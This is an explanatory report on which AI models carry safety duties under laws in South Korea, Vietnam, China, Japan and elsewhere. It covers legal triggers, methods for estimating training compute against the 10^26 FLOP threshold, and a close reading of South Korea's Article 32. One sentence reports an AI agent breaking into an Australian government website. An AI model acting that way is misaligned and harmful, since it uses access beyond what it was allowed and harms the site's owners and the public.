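# Which AI models carry safety duties under national laws outside the United States and the European Union

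## How a law decides which AI carries safety duties

An AI safety law requires companies to look for dangers in the AI they build or sell, reduce them, and report on them to a public authority. The best-known examples are the European Union's AI Act and the state laws of California and New York. Elsewhere, China has had rules for public generative AI services since 2023. South Korea, Japan and Vietnam passed general AI laws between December 2024 and December 2025, and in 2026 Australia announced plans to legislate. A company that sells AI in several of these countries has to check whether each country's law covers its product.

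A law assigns safety duties through a trigger, which is the condition that must be met before a developer or provider has those duties. Legislators need a trigger because their definitions of AI are so wide. *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VGP, 2026), the translation on the Vietnamese government's news portal, defines AI as the electronic execution of human abilities such as learning, reasoning and perception. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET, 2025), a Georgetown University research center's translation of South Korea's law, gives nearly the same definition. Both definitions cover spam filters and parking garage cameras that read license plates. Without a trigger, the makers of these products would have to do the same risk assessments as the makers of the most capable models.

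A law's trigger also reflects a guess about which AI systems are dangerous. According to the opening findings of California's 2025 statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), legislators wanted to track risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that the state may then need another law.

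Vague triggers also cause trouble. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it put broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The legislature then rewrote the definitions.

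### Model, system, service and company

A supermarket chain's app might include a chat assistant. When a shopper asks for a dinner for four under $20, the assistant suggests a recipe and fills the basket. This depends on three different things, often provided by three different firms.

An AI lab trained the model, a very large set of numbers used to turn one piece of text into another. A software company built the system around it by adding standing instructions, a link to the supermarket's stock list, a filter for unsafe answers, and a tool that can add items to a basket. The supermarket offers the service by making the assistant available under its own name to shoppers in a particular country.

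Laws differ in whether they regulate the model, the system, the service or the company, and the choice matters because each has properties that the others lack. The amount of computation used in training is a property of the model, and it stays the same whether the model suggests recipes or screens loan applicants. The field of use is a property of the system, availability to the public is a property of the service, and revenue is a property of the company. A law that regulates models can therefore miss a dangerous product that runs on a small model, and a law that regulates public services can miss a powerful model that a lab uses only internally.

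California defines the model and the company separately. A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and it has heavier duties. The supermarket and the software company haven't trained a model, so any duties fall on the lab.

Vietnam regulates AI systems and defines a provider as anyone who puts a system into circulation or use under their own name or trademark, even if a third party developed it. A supermarket that puts its brand on an AI assistant supplied by a software company can therefore be a provider, with a provider's duties. The software company is a developer if it controls the system's technical design. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

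The safety duty in Article 32 of South Korea's AI Framework Act applies to an "AI system", but the main measurement is the computation used to train the model inside that system. Anyone applying that test has to identify the model a product uses.

### Six kinds of trigger

Legislators have used six kinds of trigger so far, and several laws use more than one.

- Training compute: the developer used more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train the model. South Korea sets the number at 10^26 and adds two further conditions.
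- Assessed capability or risk: someone judges what the system can do or how much harm it could cause. In Vietnam, providers sort their own systems into low, medium and high risk.
- Field of use: the system does a kind of work that the law lists as sensitive. South Korea's list of "high-impact" fields includes drinking water, nuclear facilities, loan assessments and the grading of schoolchildren.
- Offer to the public: the company opens the service to people in general. China requires providers of public generative AI services to file them for security assessment and listing.
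- Official designation: an authority puts the system on a list. Vietnam's Prime Minister issues a list of high-risk systems.
- An incident that has occurred: something has already gone wrong. After a serious incident in Vietnam, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities.

Compute is the most technical of these. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly a single addition or multiplication. Laws count the total used in training, regardless of how fast the computers were. The count is only an indirect measure of danger. A recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, describes it as one of several approximations of what a model can do, and one that regulators should adjust as technology changes.

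For comparison, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" above 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. California and New York set the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. The New York figure comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

Secondary pages sometimes confuse these numbers, which also have different legal effects. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold belongs to the class with safety duties, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold by decision. In the two American states, the figure is part of the definition, so a model that used less compute is not a frontier model. An earlier text of the New York bill, still on the State Senate's website, combined 10^26 operations with a computing cost of more than $100 million. The amended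 Act replaces the cost test with one based on the developer's revenue, so a page that gives the $100 million figure as current law is out of date.

When a law has several conditions, its scope depends on whether a system must meet all of them or just one. A system meets South Korea's conditions for high-performance AI only if it passes the compute threshold, uses state-of-the-art technology and threatens broad, serious harm, according to 김 (2026) in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, an overview in ZDNet Korea. In Vietnam, each trigger applies on its own, so a system in the low-risk tier escapes the duties of the higher tiers, but its provider must still act if a serious incident occurs.

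One law can also set different duties for different triggers. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the Korean Act covers only three areas: high-impact AI, the safety of high-performance AI, and transparency for generative AI. A system outside one category can still fall under another. For example, a hospital tool built on a modest model may be high-impact without being high-performance.

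Whether an event triggers a safety duty can depend on how the law defines an incident. Vietnam's definition includes events that only pose a risk of significant harm, so a near miss can qualify, and it names cybersecurity among the interests at stake. California's definition is narrower. Loss of control of a frontier model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, though the definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk and certain kinds of deception by the model.

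### Six questions to put to any law

In *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026), the Korean law firm Shin & Kim analyzes Korea's AI Basic Act by asking who, when, what and how. A slightly longer list of questions also works for the other laws. Asking them in order saves effort because an early "no" often ends the inquiry. For example, a company that has never trained a model does not need to count operations under California's law.

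1. Who is regulated? Look for the defined roles, and then for the exemptions. Vietnam distinguishes developers, providers, deployers (who use a system in their work) and users, and it leaves out AI activities solely for defense, security or cryptography. New York exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI.

2. What is the object: a model, a system or a service? Check the definitions article, since everyday usage is no guide. California's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" begins by calling it an "engineered or machine-based system".

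3. At what stage does the duty begin? It can start in training, in internal use or at release. In California a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. Both California and New York also require large developers to send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Vietnam's classification duty comes later, before a provider puts the system into use. In South Korea, by Shin & Kim's reading, the duties apply when an operator provides the AI.

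4. What is the threshold, and who decides whether the AI has crossed it? A compute figure is a matter of arithmetic, at least in principle. A risk tier is a judgment. Vietnam leaves the first judgment to the provider, but officials can order a new classification, or suspend the system's use, if they find discrepancies or dishonest declarations.

5. What connects the AI to the territory? New York's Act reaches frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Vietnam's covers foreign organizations that take part in AI activities in the country.

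6. What duty follows? A company may be covered and still owe very little. South Korean operators of high-performance AI must identify, assess and reduce risks, set up a system to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the science minister. A provider of a high-risk system in Vietnam cannot put it into service until it has passed a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements. In Japan the only direct duty on business is to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures.

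On the fifth question, South Korea's Act has a size test that readers can mistake for a safety threshold. A foreign operator with no office there may have to appoint a domestic representative if it has any one of at least KRW 1 trillion (about $662 million) in total annual revenue, KRW 10 billion ($6.6 million) in revenue from AI services, or a million average daily Korean users, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. A company can meet this test without running any high-performance AI.

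In Vietnam, the supermarket chain is a provider because it launches the assistant under its own brand. The duties attach to the AI system and begin before launch. The assistant is medium-risk if shoppers could mistake it for a human clerk. Vietnam's law applies because the app serves shoppers there. The chain must then prepare a classification file, notify the Ministry of Science and Technology through an online portal, and make sure shoppers know they are talking to a machine. New York's law does not cover the same chain, because it has not trained a frontier model.

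California's law also requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does fairly well on predictability, since developers plan their training runs, but less well on outside verification, because the developer usually holds the records.

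### Laws in force and plans

In early December 2026 the national laws and plans stood as follows.

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Date | Binding on companies? | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Framework Act and enforcement decree | In force January 22, 2026 | Yes, with most fines deferred | Training compute with two other conditions; field of use |
| China | Interim Measures for generative AI services | In force August 2023 | Yes | Offer to the public |
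| Vietnam | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force March 1, 2026 | Yes | Assessed risk; designation; incident |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Mostly in force June 4, 2025 | Duty to make an effort, no penalties | No threshold |
| Kazakhstan | Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force January 2026 | Yes | Assessed risk |
| Taiwan | AI Basic Act | In force January 2026 | Mainly binds government | Assessed risk |
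| Peru | Law 31814 and its regulation | 2023 and 2025 | Yes | Assessed risk; field of use |
| Australia | Government plan for legislation | Announced 2026 | Not yet | Not settled |
| United Kingdom, Brazil, Canada, India | Proposals, policies or guidelines | Various | Not yet | Varies by proposal |

Laws that are in force differ in how they are enforced. South Korea's science ministry is deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as loss of life, according to the International Trade Administration. The duties still apply during that time. Japan's Act has no penalties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*. The government can analyze cases where AI has infringed people's rights and advise the businesses involved, and Japanese news outlets expect it to be able to name offenders in serious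 cases. These powers may well worry a Japanese company, but they do not create a safety duty with a threshold.

Australia has announced independent assessments, mandatory incident reports and a dedicated regulator, after OpenAI told the government in September that an AI agent had broken into a government website. 김 reported that the criteria for coverage and the starting date were still open in mid-November, so a company can prepare for the law but cannot yet check whether it covers a particular model. The text of New York's RAISE Act, by contrast, is final. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

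Governments often put the decisive numbers in regulations that they can change without a new statute, so the details also depend on the date. South Korea's president signed the enforcement decree on January 21, 2026, one day before the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. By May the ministry had proposed changes to the decree, which were planned to take effect on July 21. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) lists the main ones, which concern public procurement, subsidies, venture funding and research institutes. None of these changes the safety threshold, which 김 still gave as 10^26 in November.

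## Counting a model's training compute

The leading labs seldom publish how many operations their models took to train, so outsiders who want to check a model against the 10^26 threshold have to estimate it. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose database covers more than 3,700 models. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. One uses the size of the model and the amount of training data, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran.

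### From the model and its data

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes two operations. During training it must also work backward through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, and that takes about four more. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the institute's database, gives the resulting formula for language models:

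Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A developer who goes through the same text twice counts its tokens twice.

For a model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the calculation is 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 20% above the threshold.

Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters in total. The router picks two of eight experts for each token, so only about 13 billion parameters are active at a time. The computer has to hold all 47 billion in memory but does only as much arithmetic as it would for a 13-billion-parameter model, so the formula uses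 the number of active parameters.

Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on 15.5 trillion tokens takes about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 1/34 of the 10^26 threshold. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about this size. Lockwood's *Kimi K2.5* lists 32.6 billion active parameters and 1.04 trillion in total. Using the total parameter count in the formula would wrongly give 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold.

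Token counts also depend on how each developer splits up text. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a South Korean model, puts the training data at 12.5 trillion tokens and estimates that the same text would make more than 15 trillion with any of the other tokenizers it compares. The formula should use 12.5 trillion, because that is the number of tokens the model processed.

### From the chips and the time

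The second method needs no information about the model:

Training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that they reach in practice. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI estimates that it is typically 30% to 50% in large training runs.

Suppose a lab runs 50,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can do 10^15 operations per second, roughly the peak of an Nvidia H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, and utilization is estimated at 40%. The total is about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and the run passes the 10^26 threshold on day 58. Even at 30% utilization, the total would be over the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^26. In a 60-day run, the result would depend on the utilization estimate, because the same chips would do 7.8 × 10^25 operations at 30%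 and 1.3 × 10^26 at 50%.

Peak speed also depends on numerical precision, since chips work faster on numbers with fewer digits. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for Nvidia's H800 chip in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.513 × 10^15 in 8-bit. Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a lab that switches to 8-bit arithmetic can reach the threshold sooner on the same hardware.

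When both methods are possible, Epoch AI prefers the first, because outsiders usually have to assume the utilization. In an analysis of 63 frontier models released since 2018, it had utilization figures for only 22. A developer is better placed to know the utilization of its own hardware. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that follows the hardware method in the EU's guidelines, estimates a larger model's compute from the utilization measured while training a small one.

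The legal threshold is a total number of operations, but people easily mistake it for a speed, partly because "FLOPS" often stands for operations per second. The largest known data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, could do 10^26 operations in about two days at 40% utilization, based on the capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A reader who took the threshold for a speed would wrongly conclude that no existing computer could reach it, since the 50,000 chips above have a combined peak of 5 × 10^19 operations per second, two million times less than 10^26.

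### What belongs in the total

Neither formula specifies which computing to include across a modern model's many stages of development. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), a recital of the EU's AI Act covers activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining (the first and usually longest stage), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Executive Order 14110, a since-revoked American order that also used 10^26, did not specify how to treat fine-tuning.

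During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some published totals omit this stage, although it is plainly training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, counts pretraining, distillation and supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning. Its chart also compares the model with others whose totals cover different stages, in one case only one stage. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) counts every prompt and response token. *Thomson* also includes 32 chips that only scored answers.

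The usual formula also fits reinforcement learning badly. For each token, generating an answer takes about two operations per active parameter, and learning from it takes another six. Answers that the lab discards still take the first two. The hardware method includes this work automatically if the utilization figure is suitable. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for pretraining and no more than 20% for reinforcement learning.

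**Synthetic data.** Labs increasingly train models on text written by other models, and producing that text can take more computing than the training. For *It's All Training* (2026), a team built a synthetic training set and logged 16,044 chip-hours, including 10,804 for generating text and 4,936 for training. Producing the final set took 6,145 of those hours, or about 4.4 × 10^21 FLOP by the team's estimate, and the rest went to exploratory work. These figures exclude the team's calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the first examples on Google's chips.

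**A distilled model's teacher.** In distillation, a lab trains a small "student" model on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the first example generates 10 trillion tokens, and a student with 30 billion active parameters trains on them once. The student's own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the compute used to generate the tokens brings the total to 2.2 × 10^25, and adding the teacher's training as well brings it to 1.4 × 10^26. Only the last figure passes the threshold. The EU's recital seems to support the middle figure, since it names synthetic data generation but not the training of the model that generates the data. If the teacher belongs to another company, the student's developer may be unable to calculate either of the larger figures. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted more than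 13 million exchanges from its Claude models.

**Fine-tuning another firm's model.** A software company might spend 10^24 operations adapting an open model that took 1.2 × 10^26 to train. The adapted model took 1.21 × 10^26 operations in total, of which the software company performed less than 1%. The model exceeds the threshold if the law counts all of these operations, but not if it counts only each company's own. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes the base model's operations in the total and records fine-tuning separately. When counting how many models exceed a threshold, it treats those built from the same base as one, so the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count once. It warns that some policy frameworks may instead count each deployed variant.

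**Failed runs and experiments.** Epoch defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system, which leaves out abandoned attempts. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's over slightly later periods. If a law counted all research computing, a model's total could grow severalfold, though probably by less than the spending figures suggest, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. When a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, only the work done before the copy was saved shaped the final model and belongs in its total.

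Using a finished model to answer questions doesn't add to its training compute, because its parameters no longer change. Each token takes about two operations per active parameter. If the model with 32 billion active parameters processed a trillion tokens a day, it would use as much computing in under seven weeks as its whole training took. Counting those operations would push popular models toward the threshold simply because people used them. The extra work that "reasoning" models do when they spend longer on a question to improve the answer isn't training compute either. It becomes training compute only when the lab feeds the output back into training, as in reinforcement learning.

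### Which models exceed 10^26

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated to be above the threshold. In a 2026 summary, Epoch still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch gives each database entry one of three confidence labels. For a "confident" estimate, it believes with 90% confidence that the true figure is within a factor of 3. For "likely" the factor is 10, and for "speculative" it is 31. Applying those factors to estimates that Epoch AI published for models released up to December 2025 gives these ranges:

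| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Label | 90% range | Position against 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 | Probably above |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 3.5 × 10^25 to 3.5 × 10^27 | Probably above |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.0 × 10^27 | Uncertain |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 4.8 × 10^23 to 4.7 × 10^26 | Probably below |
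| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 4.4 × 10^24 | Likely | 4.4 × 10^23 to 4.4 × 10^25 | Below |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 4.2 × 10^23 to 4.2 × 10^25 | Below |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 3.6 × 10^24 | Confident | 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 | Below |

Even Grok 4 doesn't clear the threshold at 90% confidence. The ranges may be too wide, though, because each label reflects the least certain of the figures for compute, parameters and amount of data. In an earlier list, Epoch AI put Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and called that estimate "high-precision".

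Epoch's later data has no compute figure for most of the leading closed models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. When a developer discloses too little for either formula, Epoch sometimes estimates compute from test scores, using models with known compute as a guide. In trials on such models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. Epoch doesn't use this method for reasoning models. Its estimates can also be dropped from later data. Epoch's earlier list put Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, based mainly on the presumed size of related models. The later data lists its compute as "unknown", so a compliance file that cited the earlier estimate would rely on a figure Epoch no longer publishes there.

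*Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably sized for 10 to 25 times the compute of the original GPT-4. Using Epoch's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, that is about 2 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Very few models have a published estimate above 10^26, but the true number is almost certainly higher. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. It projected more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast, gives a 90% range of 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Both forecasts are extrapolations, and they fit the trend Epoch AI reported in November 2026, that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Given that growth and the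 size of the newest data centers, the leading American labs' flagship models of 2026 very likely reached 10^26, though only the labs can confirm it.

### Chinese open-weight and South Korean models

China's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have so far taken much less computing to train. On Epoch AI's central estimates, DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6 each used less than a twentieth of 10^26. Their developers have fewer chips. In 2025, according to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.ai) combined.

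Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes the model as the first open one with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* says 104 billion are active per token. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount that *Limite 1B* cites for Alibaba's Qwen3, pretraining took about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than double the EU's threshold but less than a quarter of South Korea's. Reaching South Korea's threshold of 10^26 through pretraining alone would take about 160 trillion tokens. Mistakenly using total parameters instead of active ones would give 6 × 10^26, well above that threshold. Reinforcement learning could close the gap only if it used about three and a half times as much compute as pretraining.

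South Korea's government supports four teams that are building national models: Motif-3, K-EXAONE 2.0, A.X K2 and Solar Open2 250B. Shin & Kim's *4개 정예팀 독자 AI 파운데이션 모델* (2026) reports that all four are on Epoch's list of notable models. Being on the list does not show whether a model meets the threshold, because a model can qualify by being highly cited or by costing more than $1 million to train, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's data.

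SK Telecom's A.X K2 is the best documented of the four. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters out of 688 billion, and a pretraining budget of about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. Each chip can do about 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 40% utilization the total is about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Even at full speed throughout, and in 8-bit arithmetic at twice the rate, the total would be only 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

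The other three are probably below the threshold too. Motif-3 was pretrained on 12.5 trillion tokens, so it would need about 1.3 trillion active parameters to reach 10^26 operations in pretraining, 40 times as many as A.X K2 has. If the "250B" in Solar Open2's name is its total parameter count, it would need at least 67 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, even with every parameter active. The evidence for K-EXAONE 2.0 is indirect. The science ministry described all four teams as working with limited resources compared with global technology companies. On these estimates, none of the flagship models that the South Korean government is paying for would meet the compute condition in the country's safety rules.

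## Testing a model against South Korea's safety threshold

The leading American labs have customers in South Korea, and their newest flagship models have very likely passed 10^26 operations. Article 32 of the AI Framework Act imposes safety duties on a company only if it is an "AI business operator" and its AI system meets the conditions in Article 24 of the enforcement decree.

Much of the English-language commentary describes drafts from September 2025, so it helps to check which version a summary describes. The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists the Act as No. 21311, promulgated on January 20, 2026, and Digital Policy Alert gives the decree's number as 36053. Shin & Kim uses the term "large-scale AI" where most others use "high-performance AI", but both refer to the systems under Article 32.

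### Is the company an AI business operator?

The Act defines an operator broadly, as any company, organization, individual or government body engaged in business related to the AI industry. This is the definition as quoted by the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

The two types of operator are development operators, which develop and provide AI, and utilization operators, which use AI provided by a development operator to offer products or services. One company can be both, according to Shin & Kim, and people who only receive an AI product or service are "users" without duties. For the supermarket's shopping assistant, the lab would be a development operator and the software company a utilization operator. The supermarket would probably be a utilization operator too, since it offers shoppers a service that runs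 on the lab's model. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, warns that a "provider" or "deployer" under the EU's AI Act could be either type of operator, so companies can't carry over their EU role.

Both types of operator depend on the word "provide", whose meaning is in dispute. One example is a bank that builds its own AI and uses it to decide who gets a loan. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, gave this example at a seminar in Seoul on November 16, 2026, which ZDNet Korea covered in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026). The bank could argue that it isn't a development operator because it provides loans and uses the AI only internally. It could add that it isn't a utilization operator because no other company supplied the AI.

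Kang warned that a bank using AI to judge applicants might not count as an operator, and asked for a clearer definition to rule out that reading. If the bank is not an operator, it may not have to tell applicants that AI is judging them, and applicants who don't know that are unlikely to contest the result.

The bank would have a weaker argument if it had bought the AI from a software vendor. The vendor would be a development operator, and the bank would be using the vendor's AI to offer a service, which is close to the definition of a utilization operator. On the narrow reading, two banks could score the same applicants in the same way, and only the one that bought its software would have duties.

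Shin & Kim gives the example of a company that develops generative AI and uses it to provide a loan-screening service, which makes it both a development and a utilization operator. This seems to suggest that a bank screening its own customers with AI it developed would also be both. But the example could describe a firm that sells screening to banks, so it doesn't settle the bank's status.

Other parts of the law favor the broader reading. The Act lists loan assessment as a high-impact field, according to CSET's translation, and that entry would lose much of its effect if lenders could avoid it by building their own software. The decree also exempts operators from giving advance notice of AI they use only for internal work, an exemption that would have little purpose if internal use never counted. Neither point is conclusive, because a bank might be an operator because of another product,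 such as a customer chatbot, and the exemption may exist for companies in that position. It is safer for a bank to assume that it is an operator.

For Article 32, the dispute matters more to AI labs than to banks, because a bank's loan model is unlikely to come near 10^26 operations. But a lab may use its most capable model internally for months before releasing it. If duties apply only when an operator provides AI, as Shin & Kim reads the Act, Article 32 does not cover a model available only inside the lab. Once the lab releases the model, its risk assessment must also cover training, because the duty applies to the whole life cycle.

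Before the Act took effect, industry groups objected to its definition of "AI business operator". The American technology trade association CCIA (2025) called the term too broad and said that the Act and the draft decree applied it inconsistently. It asked the ministry to separate the duties of companies that build AI systems from those of companies that use them in their own services. The ministry's 2026 draft rules for Article 32 partly make this distinction.

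### The three conditions

The safety duties apply to an AI system if:

1. its developer used at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute to train it,
2. it uses state-of-the-art AI technology, and
3. it could have broad and serious effects on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

A system has to meet all three conditions. Shin & Kim, citing Article 24 of the decree three weeks after it took effect, joins them with "and", as does the International Trade Administration. BSA's August 24 comments to the ministry (2026) and 김's November overview both state that AI must satisfy every condition.

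Summaries of the 2025 draft can give the impression that a system need not meet all three conditions. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the duties as applying to systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* lists advanced systems with a certain level of training "as well as" systems that could significantly affect life, safety or rights. Cooley's summary, from the week after the Act took effect, mentions only the compute figure. The "or" and "as well as" were probably loose paraphrase, since Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) describes the same September drafts as requiring all three conditions together.

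A model must meet all of Article 32's conditions to be covered, so a small model falls outside the article however dangerous it is. For example, a biology model trained with 10^24 operations would not be covered even if it were shown to be good at designing pathogens. One bill before the National Assembly would let the government designate high-risk models, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026).

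The ministry's August 2026 draft notice partly specifies what counts toward the compute threshold. As BSA quotes it, the total includes all training-related computation, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning, but a company may leave out operations that did not materially contribute to an actual improvement in the AI's performance. Reinforcement learning therefore counts, and abandoned runs probably don't. The passages BSA quotes mention neither synthetic data generation, which could arguably count as preprocessing, nor a distilled model's teacher. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define "material contribution", and a developer whose total is close to the threshold could use that gap to get below it.

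According to Baker Botts, the ministry's 2025 draft guidelines offered three ways to measure the total: a theoretical estimate, an empirical or statistical one, and hardware logs.

The second condition, state-of-the-art technology, leaves unclear when a model must meet it. Grok 3, which is probably above the compute threshold, was state-of-the-art when xAI released it, but by the end of 2026 it was almost two years old. As BSA quotes the decree, the AI must be "built and operated" with state-of-the-art technology. If a model only has to be state-of-the-art when it is built, Grok 3 still meets the condition. If it must also be state-of-the-art while people are using it, the duties could lapse as newer models overtake it, even though it is no safer than before.

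The third condition is less demanding than it sounds because it covers many basic rights. BSA points out that South Korea's constitution protects equality, choice of occupation, privacy, freedom of expression and property, among others. Most general-purpose chatbots could affect at least one of these, so the condition's main limits are the words "broad" and "serious". A model that millions of people use for medical, legal and financial questions could easily have broad effects, while the same model inside a tool for sorting one company's invoices probably could not.

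That comparison depends on whether the duties apply to the model or the system, which BSA says neither the Act nor the draft notice makes clear. The group wants the ministry to choose the model, because one language model can be used in hundreds of translation apps and chatbots. The company that knows the most about the model's training would then do a single assessment. A system-based rule would fit the third condition better, since risk depends partly on the tools and permissions that a product gives the model.

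### Who decides whether a system meets the conditions

The developer has to judge the second and third conditions first. Under Article 33 of the Act, an operator can send the ministry a description of its service and ask it to confirm whether the service counts as high-impact AI. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's list of articles includes no similar title for high-performance AI, but a company can still ask the ministry's help desk for guidance on its case. By late September 2026 the desk had received 461 questions online, 212 of them about transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (2026) in the newspaper Electronic Times.

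If the ministry disagrees with a company's answer, its main tools are fact-finding investigations and corrective orders. A company could presumably challenge an order in court.

Developers have an interest in concluding that their systems fall outside the rule, but their own publications limit what they can argue. A lab that advertises a model as the most capable in the world will struggle to convince the ministry that the model isn't state-of-the-art. If the lab has also published tests showing that the model can help with serious cyberattacks, it will have trouble denying that the model meets the third condition. Smaller developers publish less, so the ministry would have less to check their answers against.

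In their accounts of the rule, the latest from mid-November 2026, Shin & Kim, BSA and 김 don't name any model that the ministry considers covered. The duties don't depend on a ministry list, so a system that meets the three conditions is covered even if nobody has named it.

### The duties and the draft notice

The duties are to assess and reduce risks, monitor and respond to incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. An early analysis from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, compared the scope of Article 32 to that of SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

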